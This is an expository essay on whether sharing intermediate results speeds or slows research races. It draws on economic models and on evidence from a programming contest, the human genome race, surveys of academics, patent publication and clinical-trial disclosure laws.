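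Elton leaves because the second stage earns too little credit, so the obvious remedy is to reward late stages better. The total credit can stay at 90. If the first stage earned 59 and the second 31, Elton would stay and both scientists would still publish immediately. If the second stage earned more than about 61, Daniela would do better by keeping the first result secret. Funders and prize committees can influence this division somewhat, but much of scientific credit comes from colleagues' opinions, which nobody controls.

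Help with entry costs would also work. Elton expects to lose 0.375 by joining the second stage, so a grant of that size would keep him in. The grant only transfers money, while his participation raises welfare from 53.8 to 61.5. A funder could also reduce the cost itself by providing sequencing equipment or training newcomers.

A funder would first have to know that keeping another scientist in the race would benefit society. If the solution were worth less than about 35 a year, Elton's work on stage two would cost society more than it brought in, and paying him to stay would cause over-entry. The funder also may not know which laboratories are close to leaving. If it gave them all the same grant, most of the money would go to scientists who would have continued anyway.

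Bergstrom and colleagues ask whether scientists should sometimes have to join every stage or none. Combined with sharing, this rule would suit the microbiologists. Elton would expect 15.5 from the two stages together, so he would join, and the solution would take 1.88 years. But in the golfers' case, the university team would refuse to join at all, and the solution would take longer. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a scientist who has collected the credit for stage one could stay on the project in name and do little work.

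### What the model leaves out

Each scientist in the model has a single ability that applies to every stage, which excludes the specialists who figure in David's case for openness. Suppose a biochemist has ability 8 in working out how mutations act but can't sequence genomes. Under secrecy she can't take part. If the first stage is public, she expects to gain 0.7 by joining the second, and she and Daniela finish the project in 1.77 years on average. That is faster than under secrecy, even though Elton still leaves.

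The model also assumes that everyone knows the abilities and difficulties. Elton can work out that he would lose 0.375, but a real scientist could easily misjudge such a small amount. If the difficulty is unknown, hidden successes can make rivals quit too early, as in Song and Zhao's comparison of one firm with two. Publishing the first stage would at least show the remaining scientists that the project had got that far.

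Credit is also fixed, although beating several strong laboratories may bring a scientist more prestige than winning unopposed. If so, each departure would make the prize less attractive to those who remain. Scientists must also complete the stages in order. If they could work on several at once, a weaker scientist might move to a neglected part of the project instead of leaving.

Competitors who stay in a race may also change their effort when everyone shares. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that can't leave the race but can choose how much computing power to spend on research. Racing in secret, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the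 pace they would choose jointly, taking 69 months instead.

The companies in Gan's model also share the risk of a catastrophe, and under full openness each bears all the danger that its own research adds. They are therefore cautious partly because of that danger, which most scientific races don't involve. The danger is also why Gan counts the slower pace as an improvement. The durations come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan notes that real releases arrive late and leave some research private.

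### Whether harmful exit depends on risk aversion

Bergstrom and colleagues say that earlier models in which disclosure causes harmful exit, including Gill's, rely on risk aversion, meaning a preference for a safer payoff over a gamble with the same average. They argue that the more risk-averse competitors are, the more likely those who are behind are to leave too soon. If so, their contribution is to show that exit can slow progress even when scientists care only about the average payoff.

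Firms in Gill's model maximise expected profit, so a follower that quits after a disclosure does not do so out of risk aversion. In the worked example with α = 0.8 and a development cost of 0.5, a follower with a result of 0.22 expects to earn 0.51 if the leader stays silent, so it continues. If the leader discloses and the follower learns only that the leader will compete, its expected earnings fall to 0.49, which is below the development cost, so it quits.

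The other models they cite don't need risk aversion either. The firms in Parchomovsky's dice game and in Lichtman and colleagues' example compare average winnings with costs. Bergstrom and colleagues also list Baker and Mezzetti among those who explain disclosure as a way to drive out risk-averse rivals, but disclosure in that model mainly serves to keep the race going.

In Gill's model, the follower quits because of what it learns about the leader, whereas in Bergstrom and colleagues' model, Elton knows Daniela's ability from the start and leaves because he can collect the credit for stage one without committing himself to stage two. Bergstrom and colleagues see a parallel with an experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani, in which more people took part when intermediate results stayed private.

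Risk aversion would weaken their example. In the secret race, Elton pays 7 at the start and has a 68% chance of receiving no credit. If that gamble deterred him, Daniela would work alone and take three years. The first stage of an open race would deter him much less, since he could enter for 1 and would have a better chance of a prize. If he joined only that stage, the solution would take 2.44 years, so sharing would be nearly seven months faster than secrecy.

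## What experiments and field studies of sharing have found

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015) describes a two-week programming contest that Boudreau and Lakhani ran as an experiment on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software. Bergstrom and colleagues compare this experiment with their own argument.

### A contest with open and closed groups

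The task came from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that took 100,000 genetic sequences and worked out which gene segments had combined to form each one. An automatic test scored every program for accuracy and speed. Of the 733 people who signed up, 44% were professionals and the rest were students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill, then took them three at a time down the ranking and randomly assigned one to each of three groups, so that the groups would be equally skilled.

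Members of the closed group could not read each other's code until the contest ended. They could see each other's scores, so they knew how their rivals were progressing but not the technical knowledge behind that progress. In the open group, everyone could read a program as soon as its author submitted it for scoring. The mixed group followed the closed rules in the first week and the open rules in the second.

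Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, the people who wrote the five best programs shared all of it, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the top five shared half, and the other half went to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
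| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times people opened someone else's program | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

In the open group, 33 of 244 people (14%) took part, compared with 46 of 245 (19%) in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani call this difference significant, and say it becomes more so when they control for skill. Without that control, however, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

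The fall in effort is clearer. Participants in the open group submitted an average of 3.0 programs and reported working 10 hours, compared with 6.9 programs and 14 hours in the closed group. (The paper gives 3.9 programs for the open group, but 99 programs from 33 people is 3.0 each.) If the 60% who answered the question about hours were typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650. Some of the drop in submissions may have been tactical, because submitting a program gave it to rivals. Participants in the open group could also learn what worked from other people's scores without testing it themselves.

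Reuse was heavy in the open group, where 30 of the 33 participants read other people's programs, an average of 34 each, mostly in the first week. Another 46 people read programs but never submitted one. Some may have just been curious, while others may have seen the competition and decided not to submit.

To measure variety, three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs and counted each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group. Part of this difference reflects less work, since the open group submitted less than a third as many programs and tried more approaches per program. But its members also concentrated on fewer approaches, all among the more promising half of those tried in the experiment.

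The open group's best program scored 100 and the closed group's best scored 71. The difference was larger at the 90th percentile, where the open group scored 94 and the closed group scored 47. The median participant did no better with sharing than without it.

### Fewer contestants but better programs

The contest gives some support to Bergstrom and colleagues' claim that sharing can reduce participation, but none to their claim that this can delay a solution. The open group had fewer participants, who did about half as much work, yet it produced the best program. Reading other people's code evidently saved more effort than additional contestants would have contributed.

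The contest also doesn't test Elton's reason for leaving, because the programming task had no separate stages and taking part required only time. People may have stayed out of the open group because rivals could copy them or because first prize for the finished program was $250 instead of $500. Boudreau and Lakhani changed both at once, so their results can't separate the two effects.

They also warn that sharing may not produce better work with fewer resources everywhere. They ran only one group under each set of rules. If one exceptional programmer was in the open group, the others could copy the result, so the group's top scores are not independent evidence. The mixed group makes a fluke less likely, because its participation, effort, variety and best score all fell between the other two groups'.

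A two-week contest rewards people for improving a method that already works. If the best approach had needed two months of discouraging work, the closed group's wider search might have been more likely to find it. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore recommend sharing midway when researchers already know a good approach, and waiting until the end when they need to try many. A contest this short also can't show whether sharing affects who trains for a field or buys equipment for it. Since the organisers decided what everyone shared, the experiment can't show when racers would choose to disclose.

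### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996, a policy known as the Bermuda rules required its laboratories to post their sequences online within 24 hours. An earlier American policy had allowed six months. *Technology innovation for infectious diseases in the developing world* describes the new rules as partly a form of defensive publishing.

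In 1998, a new company called Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years. It published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera used contracts to control each gene until the public project sequenced it. Anyone could look at the data, but Celera charged substantial fees for it and required other firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery.

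*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, revised 2013) estimated how Celera's control of genes affected later research. Celera held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for up to two years. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of Celera's genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

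Celera's genes might have been less promising from the start, so Williams made two further comparisons. She followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them, and she compared Celera genes freed earlier with those freed later. Measures of how promising a gene had looked didn't predict when it was freed, which makes the second comparison fairer. She concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The gap persisted for years after the restrictions ended.

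This is an estimate of the effect of property rights, not of early release. Scientists could see both sets of genes from 2001, but the terms of use differed. To measure the effect of the 24-hour rule, a researcher would have to compare sequences that laboratories posted within a day with similar ones they held back for several months.

Williams also doesn't estimate whether society gained from Celera's entry. The company may have entered only because it expected to sell its data. After it did, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. If they were right, Celera's restrictions slowed research on 6% of genes, but its competition led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. The public laboratories had less reason than Elton to drop out, because they received what Boudreau and Lakhani describe as stable, guaranteed funding in return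 for accepting the Bermuda rules.

Engineered laboratory mice provide a similar natural experiment. *The economic impact of open science* recounts that agreements with the US National Institutes of Health made two of four types of mice much cheaper for scientists to use in 1998 and 1999. Williams reports that Murray and colleagues found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on the others. They also found evidence that property rights over the mice had reduced the variety of experiments.

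In the programming contest, by contrast, openness reduced variety. These results can both be right, because an engineered mouse is a tool that scientists can use on many problems, whereas the contestants were reading rivals' answers to a single problem. The studies of genes and mice mainly measure what later researchers did with a finished result, so they don't show how sharing affects people still racing to produce one.

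### What academics reveal before they publish

Jerry Thursby, Carolin Haeussler and colleagues surveyed more than 7,100 academics in nine fields about what they disclose before publication. Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag* reported in 2018 that about 67% had disclosed findings early, ranging from 43% of computer scientists to 78% of mathematicians. These figures count anyone who had done so for at least one study, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, so they don't measure how often researchers disclose early.

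The overall disclosure figure also includes a lot of nearly finished work. About 40% of the academics typically disclosed their findings once they were sure of them but before submitting a paper. Fewer than 7% disclosed anything at the earliest, conceptual stage. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how many would reveal an intermediate result while rivals could still use it to overtake them.

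The academics' most common reason for disclosing was to get feedback, which the models of races mostly leave out. Many also wanted to claim credit before another group did. Some hoped to deter others from working on the same problem, as the leader does in Gill's model. Marie Thursby, one of the researchers, suggested that in mathematics it is easier to tell who did what when one person builds on another's result. That would help a mathematician claim credit for a single stage.

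Chemistry World's *Study reveals that preprints are a force to be reckoned with* reports that surveyed scientists' most common reason for not disclosing was fear of losing to a rival, and that assistant professors disclosed less than their colleagues. But the survey can't show that the fear causes the secrecy. Scientists may worry more in a field where few people share because they can't see how close their rivals are.

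In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2013) asked 1,173 bioscientists in Germany and the United Kingdom about answering a colleague's private request for data or materials and about presenting unpublished results in public. Scientists who described their field as more competitive were less willing to do either.

Professors were more willing than untenured scientists to answer private requests, perhaps because they expected to stay long enough for the favour to be returned, but tenure made no difference to public sharing. Members of large teams were also more willing to answer requests but less willing to present unpublished work, which Haeussler and colleagues suggest is because they could get feedback from their own group. Scientists who thought patents important to their reputation shared less in private and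 especially in public.

Their model of public sharing shows why acknowledgement matters. A scientist has solved a share σ of a problem worth W and has a chance x of solving the rest first. With probability λ, somebody in her audience has a different piece of the solution. That person can give her feedback worth τ but will also lower her chance of winning by δ. If a rival wins, she has a chance C of receiving credit for her part. She gains by presenting her result if

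(1 − x)σWC + λτ > λ(1 − σC)δW.

The left side is the credit and feedback she expects, and the right side is her expected loss from helping a rival. Suppose W is 20, σ is 0.4, x and λ are both 0.5, δ is 0.2 and τ is 1. She then gains 3.3 by presenting if a winning rival would certainly acknowledge her, but loses 1.5 if she would get no acknowledgement.

If exposed, a rival who doesn't acknowledge her loses the credit and a further amount R of reputation. He therefore acknowledges her only when the chance of exposure is greater than σW/(W + R). With R also at 20, that threshold is 20%. If only two people are working on the problem, there is no third competitor to expose him, so he never acknowledges her.

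The survey is compatible with models in which scientists earn credit for each stage of their work and strong rivals give them more reason to publish. Those models assume that publication secures the credit, but a conference talk may not secure it, and sending a dataset to a colleague usually won't. The survey's results fit Heesen's view that scientists keep back material that earns them too little credit.

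These survey questions were about willingness to share, and the answers do not show what people shared. Someone who distrusts colleagues might describe the field as highly competitive and also say that they would refuse a request. *Information-Sharing in Academia and the Industry* (Haeussler, 2010) came closer to individual decisions, with data on 1,694 bioscientists. Both academic and industrial scientists were less likely to share information when it had more competitive value.

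### What it costs to be scooped

How much scientists lose by being scooped, or beaten to publication, affects how much they risk by helping a rival. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss with the same archive of protein structures they used to study rushed work. Scientists deposit a structure there at about the time they submit a paper, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, both have finished independently, and the team whose structure is released first wins.

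Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing papers were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. The loser therefore got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in most of the models the loser gets nothing. Most of the citation gap came from the journals in which the papers appeared.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' characteristics because winners and losers differed. More of the winners came from leading universities, for instance. Reputation also affected each team's share of the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%.

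Losing also had some effect on careers. Five years later, scientists on the losing teams were 6% less likely to be depositing structures. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer if they were new to the field. This is evidence that losing drives some people out of a field, though it doesn't show whether sharing would do the same.

Teams beaten after collecting data but before depositing a structure could still change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams beaten after depositing, tended to add more structures and say more about what the protein does, and were more likely to build on the winner's result. So a follower can learn from a leader's publication without quitting. But the archive includes only teams that eventually deposited something, so it omits those that gave up entirely.

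Scientists seem to overestimate how likely they are to be scooped and how much it would hurt them. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while the rate estimated from archive data is about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winning paper, but the actual difference was 21%. However, only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those most worried about being scooped may have been the most likely to respond.

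In the decipherment race, how much Alice loses by publishing the sign list depends on the size of the penalty for coming second. When the winner takes the whole prize of 20, publishing lowers her expected payoff by 3.9. If the winner and loser instead divided the 20 in the proportions Hill and Stein found, winning would be worth only about 2.4 more than losing. Publishing raises her chance of losing by two-ninths, which would lower her expected payoff by about 0.5, but the shorter race would save her time worth about the same, so she would lose nothing by sharing. If she believed the penalty was as large as the biologists expected, she would think that sharing lowered her expected payoff by 1.3, and might keep the list secret for no good reason.

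That calculation probably understates her risk. The 44% went to teams that had already finished their work, and a scholar halfway through reading the signs when a rival published would expect less. Losing a race may also do less harm in structural biology than in pure mathematics, because a second experiment has some value as a check on the first.

Better information about the true penalty for being scooped would give scientists less reason to hide unfinished work. But it might also make them wait longer to publish results that already earn credit, because the danger that a rival will publish first is what makes them hurry.

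Preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them, also seem less risky than many people fear. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that in a survey by the preprint server bioRxiv, about 2% of respondents said they had lost priority or their choice of journal because of a preprint. But the scientists with the most to lose may never have posted one, and a preprint is usually a complete paper, so its author gives away less of a head start than Alice would.

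### What nobody has measured together

The studies measure different outcomes, and none of them estimates the overall effect of sharing on welfare.

| Study | Sharing | Entry or exit | Speed or progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and Lakhani | Set by the organisers | Who submitted a program | Quality within two weeks |
| Williams | Set by Celera and the public project | Not measured | Amount of later research |
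| Thursby and colleagues | What academics say they have done | Not measured | Not measured |
| Haeussler and colleagues | What scientists say they would do | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hill and Stein | Not measured | Whether losers stay in the field | Delay for teams beaten before depositing |

Zhang's drug-trial records add evidence of how companies' investment responds to a rival's disclosure, but not of when a treatment reaches patients.

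No study has measured participation, repeated work, research costs and time to a solution in the same race. The TopCoder contest came closest. Because it ended on a fixed date, Boudreau and Lakhani could compare the programs' quality at the deadline but not how long each group would have needed to reach a given standard.

A research funder could collect the missing evidence by randomly choosing which of its projects must release each intermediate result and which may wait until the end. It would need to announce the rule before scientists applied, then track both those who decided not to apply and those who dropped out. Archives and journals have no record of scientists who looked at the rules and worked on something else.

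## What happens when disclosure is required

Governments already require some racers to disclose. The US patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, and US law requires drug companies to report their clinical trial results.

Rivals learn less about a firm's intentions from a required disclosure than from a voluntary one. In Gill's model, only a leader that will continue chooses to publish. If the law also requires leaders that will quit to publish, the follower has to judge the leader's intentions from the result itself. But the follower still learns as much from the result as before, and this can change whether it stays in the race.

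A rule can also bring out results that nobody would volunteer. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, say that racing inventors often face a prisoner's dilemma, so they don't reveal their work unless a rule requires it. Failures are especially likely to stay hidden, because a racer gains nothing by announcing one, and rivals who don't know about it may waste money on the same approach. In 2015 the World Health Organization called on researchers to publish negative and inconclusive trial results as well as positive ones.

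### The winner's curse

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, ask whether publishing failures makes a race more worthwhile. In their model, several firms consider investing in the same project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. Each firm receives its own evidence at no cost. A bad project eventually produces a failure and a good one never does, so a firm grows more confident the longer it goes without seeing one. Only the first firm to invest can earn anything, and only if the project is good.

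A firm that sees a failure drops out. If it does so quietly, its rivals can't tell whether it has given up or is still waiting. A firm that gets to invest first therefore faces a winner's curse, since its rival may have stayed out because of bad news.

Suppose two firms are considering a project that costs 60, initially has a 50% chance of being good, and pays 100 if it is. If the project is bad, each firm sees failures at a rate of 0.8 a year. Both firms plan to invest after nearly eight months, when each has a 40% chance of having seen a failure if the project is bad. If both try to invest, a coin toss decides which one does. The table shows what happens to one of the firms over 100 such projects.

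| | Good projects | Bad projects | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The firm has seen no failure | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| The firm invests, and its rival keeps failures secret | 25 | 21 | 54% |
| The firm invests, and its rival publishes failures | 25 | 9 | 74% |

Judging by its own evidence alone, the firm would expect to gain 2.5 by investing. But its rival has secretly dropped out of 12 of the 30 bad projects. The firm wins all 12 of those and half of the others, good or bad. Only 54% of the projects it invests in are good, so it loses an average of 5.7 on each.

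### Why publishing failures may change nothing

If both firms published their failures, the same plan would earn 13.5 per investment. But each firm would try to invest slightly before the other, and they would keep moving their dates earlier until the profit was gone. In the example, both invest after three months. If neither has reported a failure by then, the project has a 60% chance of being good, which is just enough to cover the cost.

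If the firms keep their failures secret, neither invests during the first six months. After that they must choose their dates at random, because a firm that knew its rival's date could invest just before it, winning more often and avoiding the curse. The expected profit is again zero. Publishing failures helps firms learn faster, but they respond by investing sooner, and the two effects cancel out. Either way, a firm invests in two-thirds of the bad projects.

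Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of identical firms when the winner takes everything. The result depends on competition, since an authority that could choose the investment date would have no rival to beat and would always benefit from more disclosure.

The result also assumes that society values success and failure as the firms do. Publishing failures brings investment forward without changing the chance that it succeeds, so the public gains only if investments benefit it on average. In the example, 60% of investments succeed, so if a bad project harms the public more than 1.5 times as much as a good one helps, the public is better off when firms keep their failures secret and therefore invest later.

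The model is of little use for judging whether required disclosure discourages firms from starting research, because evidence is free in the model and identical competitors expect to earn nothing whether or not disclosure is required.

### When a uniform rule backfires

Disclosure affects welfare when one firm discloses more than the other. The more secretive firm has the advantage because it learns about more of its rival's failures than it reveals of its own. If one firm in the example publishes every failure and the other publishes none, the secretive firm can safely wait six months before investing. Its expected profit is then 6.7, while its rival's is zero. Together, the firms do better than under equal disclosure, and they invest in 44% of the bad projects instead of 67%.

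A regulator can rarely tell one firm to publish its failures and its competitor to withhold them. Suppose one firm publishes none of its failures, the other publishes half, and their joint profit is 3.3. A new rule then makes each firm publish an additional 50% of its failures. Their joint profit falls to 2.7 because the firm that knew less is now willing to invest sooner, which forces its better-informed rival to hurry.

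The same rule would help if competition were milder. If the firm that came second also received 20 from a good project, the rule would raise joint profits from 23.3 to 23.7. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making races less winner-take-all before promoting disclosure. In this example, the whole gain goes to the more secretive firm, which might lobby for the rule.

A government could instead pay firms for each failure they publish and let them choose their own policies in advance. Secrecy is most valuable against an open rival, so a moderate payment encourages the firms to choose different policies from each other. In the winner-take-all example, the best payment is 6.7. Each firm is then equally likely to publish everything or nothing, so their policies differ half the time, and their joint profit averages 3.3 after subtracting the payments. The gain would disappear with no payment,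 because both firms would publish nothing, or with a payment above 13.3, because both would publish everything.

This remedy requires firms to commit to a policy before they know their results, because a firm that waited until it had seen a failure would always take the subsidy. The calculation leaves out the cost of raising the subsidy and any benefit to people outside the race, such as researchers who could use the published failures in other projects.

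### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

The US patent office used to keep each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average around 2000, and it never published applications that failed. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, it publishes applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 once 18 months have passed. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed such a rule, arguing that it would harm inventors.

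The law gave inventors some protection. Those who didn't want foreign patents could opt out of publication, and about 15% of the inventors who applied only in the United States did so. Once a patent was granted, the inventor could also claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant.

If early publication prevents duplicated work, fewer inventors should try to patent something already in an earlier application. Lück and colleagues counted how often examiners cited a given patent as a reason to reject claims in later applications. They estimated the new law's effect in three ways.

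| Comparison | Fall in rejections by American examiners | Fall in rejections by European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed in the month before the law took effect and the month after | 10–13% | 5–10% |
| American and European patents on the same inventions | No data | 7% |
| Inventors who applied only in the United States and those who also applied abroad | 4–5% | 3–4% |

The last comparison gives the smallest effect because it measures only how much more the law affected the first group than the second. Foreign offices were already publishing the second group's applications after 18 months, but rejections citing that group's American patents still fell, probably because American publication attracted more attention. Lück and colleagues also found that patents whose inventors had opted out led to no fewer rejections than similar patents from before the law.

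The European figures are more reliable than the American ones because the American records of rejections begin in March 2008. By then, most of the patents in the comparison would have been public for years even without the new law.

Both sets of figures could also reflect a change in which document examiners cite. Under the new law, an invention appears first as a published application and then as a patent. If examiners began citing the application instead of the patent, rejections citing the patent would fall even if inventors duplicated just as much work. Lück and colleagues answer that rejections also fell as a share of all European citations to the patents, which wouldn't happen if examiners had switched equally for every kind of citation. But examiners had more reason to switch when rejecting a claim, because the application's earlier publication date could then be decisive.

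Even a real fall in duplicated claims needn't mean less duplicated research, because an inventor may do the same work and then leave out the claims somebody else has already made. Lück and colleagues found no drop in research spending after the law, and suggest that firms may have spent the money they saved on other projects.

In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied how inventors used information that the law made public about a year and a half sooner. Their 2022 working paper compares each of 316,563 American applications with a European application for the same invention. After the law took effect, later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first citations came sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, while patents on more distantly related subjects overlapped more. Inventors seem to have avoided what others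 had already claimed and borrowed more from neighbouring fields.

Hegde and colleagues expected the law to affect research spending in two opposing ways. Published applications make it cheaper to invent something new, but firms may do less research if they can rely on other people's. The first effect seems to have been larger. The law changed publication dates most for firms in fields with slow patent examination, and firms increased their research spending by 4% for each additional 16 months of change. This compares firms with each other, so it doesn't show how much the law changed research spending overall.

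Early publication also helped inventors sell their ideas. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that once the law required it, biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about ten months sooner.

### Learning from a rival's failed drug

Patent applications mostly describe inventions that work, but many clinical trials fail. A rival's failure leaves a drug company with one fewer competitor, but it also suggests that a similar drug may not work. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) measured which effect was stronger, using 10,639 projects in the second phase of human trials between 1997 and 2014.

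Companies' responses to a rival's failure depended on how similar the projects were. When the failed drug treated the same disease and acted on the same biological target as a company's own drug, the company became 109% more likely to drop its project over the next six months. This would raise the usual rate of 1.2% a quarter to about 2.5%. If the failed drug had the same target but treated a different disease, the increase was 17%. If it treated the same disease through a different target, there was no change on average, although companies with few competitors became more likely to continue.

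In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug and gave Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version.

Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. But Krieger found no rise in closures during the nine months before a rival's announcement, which makes learning the more likely explanation. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have spent 3.7% more time in total on second-phase trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

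Companies can also draw the wrong conclusion from a competitor's failure. Krieger cites a review of AstraZeneca's projects in which about half of the safety failures in human trials were unrelated to the drug's intended target. A competitor that responded to such a failure by abandoning its own drug for the same target might have given up on a treatment that worked.

### Requiring companies to report their trials

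The companies in Krieger's study learned of failures from press releases, financial filings and similar sources, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a disclosure rule. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a 2007 American law that requires companies to publish detailed trial results, whether good or bad. Before the law, companies could usually find out that a rival's trial had started or stopped, but not its exact results.

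After the law, the chance that a company suspended a project in a given year rose by 4.7 percentage points. The average from 2002 to 2012 was 11%. Companies also started fewer new projects. The financial crisis began soon after the law passed and could also have led companies to suspend projects, so Hsu and colleagues compared diseases. Medical journals had been pushing academic researchers to register their trials since 2004, so the law should have revealed the most about diseases that mainly companies were studying. Suspensions did rise more for those diseases, but the estimated difference between a disease that only companies studied and one that only academics studied is 2.7 points, which doesn't account for the whole increase.

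Companies also responded to each other differently after the law. Before it, a company was less likely to suspend a project after its rivals had suspended theirs, perhaps because it welcomed the reduced competition. Afterward, it was more likely to suspend a project when rivals had done so, especially if they had published details of a failure. This supports the view that companies were learning from the reports.

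Many companies didn't obey the law requiring them to report trial results. The law generally allows one year for reporting, but only about 30% of the trials in the 2022 draft of Kao's *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* had results in the official registry within two years. The draft covers trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. Regulators could fine companies $10,000 a day but didn't publicly threaten to until 2021. Kao (2025) also found that companies became 13% less likely to report a trial's results after regulators approved a competitor's drug.

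The 13% drop in reporting comes from comparing trials of treatments for the same disease before and after a competitor's important new drug won approval. Because companies can't predict the approval date exactly, they are unlikely to have changed their plans in advance. In the draft, the reporting rate fell by 5.3 percentage points from a base of 41%. Companies withheld results from successful projects as well as failed ones, so they weren't only hiding bad news. Kao suggests they feared helping competitors, losing sales or weakening later patent applications.

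By contrast, Chandrika Rathee found that companies tend to report results to the registry sooner when competition intensifies, according to RSM's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*. The effect may depend on whether the rival drug is already approved or still in trials.

If disclosure rules are weakly enforced, a company can hide its own failures while learning from competitors that report theirs. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, this unequal disclosure raises joint profits, but only the secretive company benefits, which would give honest companies a reason to stop reporting.

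### Less duplication or fewer attempts

The patent law and the drug-trial law seem to have had opposite effects on research. One likely reason is that other firms can build on published inventions, but they mostly use published failures to decide what to abandon. Another is that patent applicants keep a claim to what they reveal, whereas a company that reports a failed trial gets nothing from competitors who then avoid repeating it. The evidence that patent publication didn't reduce research is therefore of little use in predicting the effects of a rule that would force racers to give away unprotected intermediate results.

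Whether dropping drug projects saves money overall depends on how informative rivals' failures are. Kao cites a median cost of $8.6 million for a second-phase trial, and Krieger cites a 16% chance that a drug entering that phase will win approval. If a company dropped such a project at random, society would gain only if an approved drug was worth less than $54 million after the cost of later trials. If a rival's failure had already cut the chance of approval to 2%, that threshold would rise to $430 million.

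Hsu and colleagues tried to compare the law's health gains and losses. After the law, drugs from the companies it affected most caused fewer serious side effects. In diseases where reports of such effects grew slowly, the years of healthy life lost to disease fell by 8.8%. But they estimate that if diseases with slow growth in drug projects had received as much investment as those with fast growth, patients would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of healthy life, a reduction of 8.3%. These figures come from different groups of diseases, which may also have differed in other ways, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the law's overall effect.

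Most of this research measures duplication and exit better than entry. Lück and colleagues count overlapping patent claims, and Krieger follows projects that companies had already begun. Hegde and colleagues' spending figures include both effects but can't separate them. Hsu and colleagues count new projects, but only in diseases that a company had worked on during the previous three years. Their count would miss a company that stayed out of a field to avoid having to publish its results.
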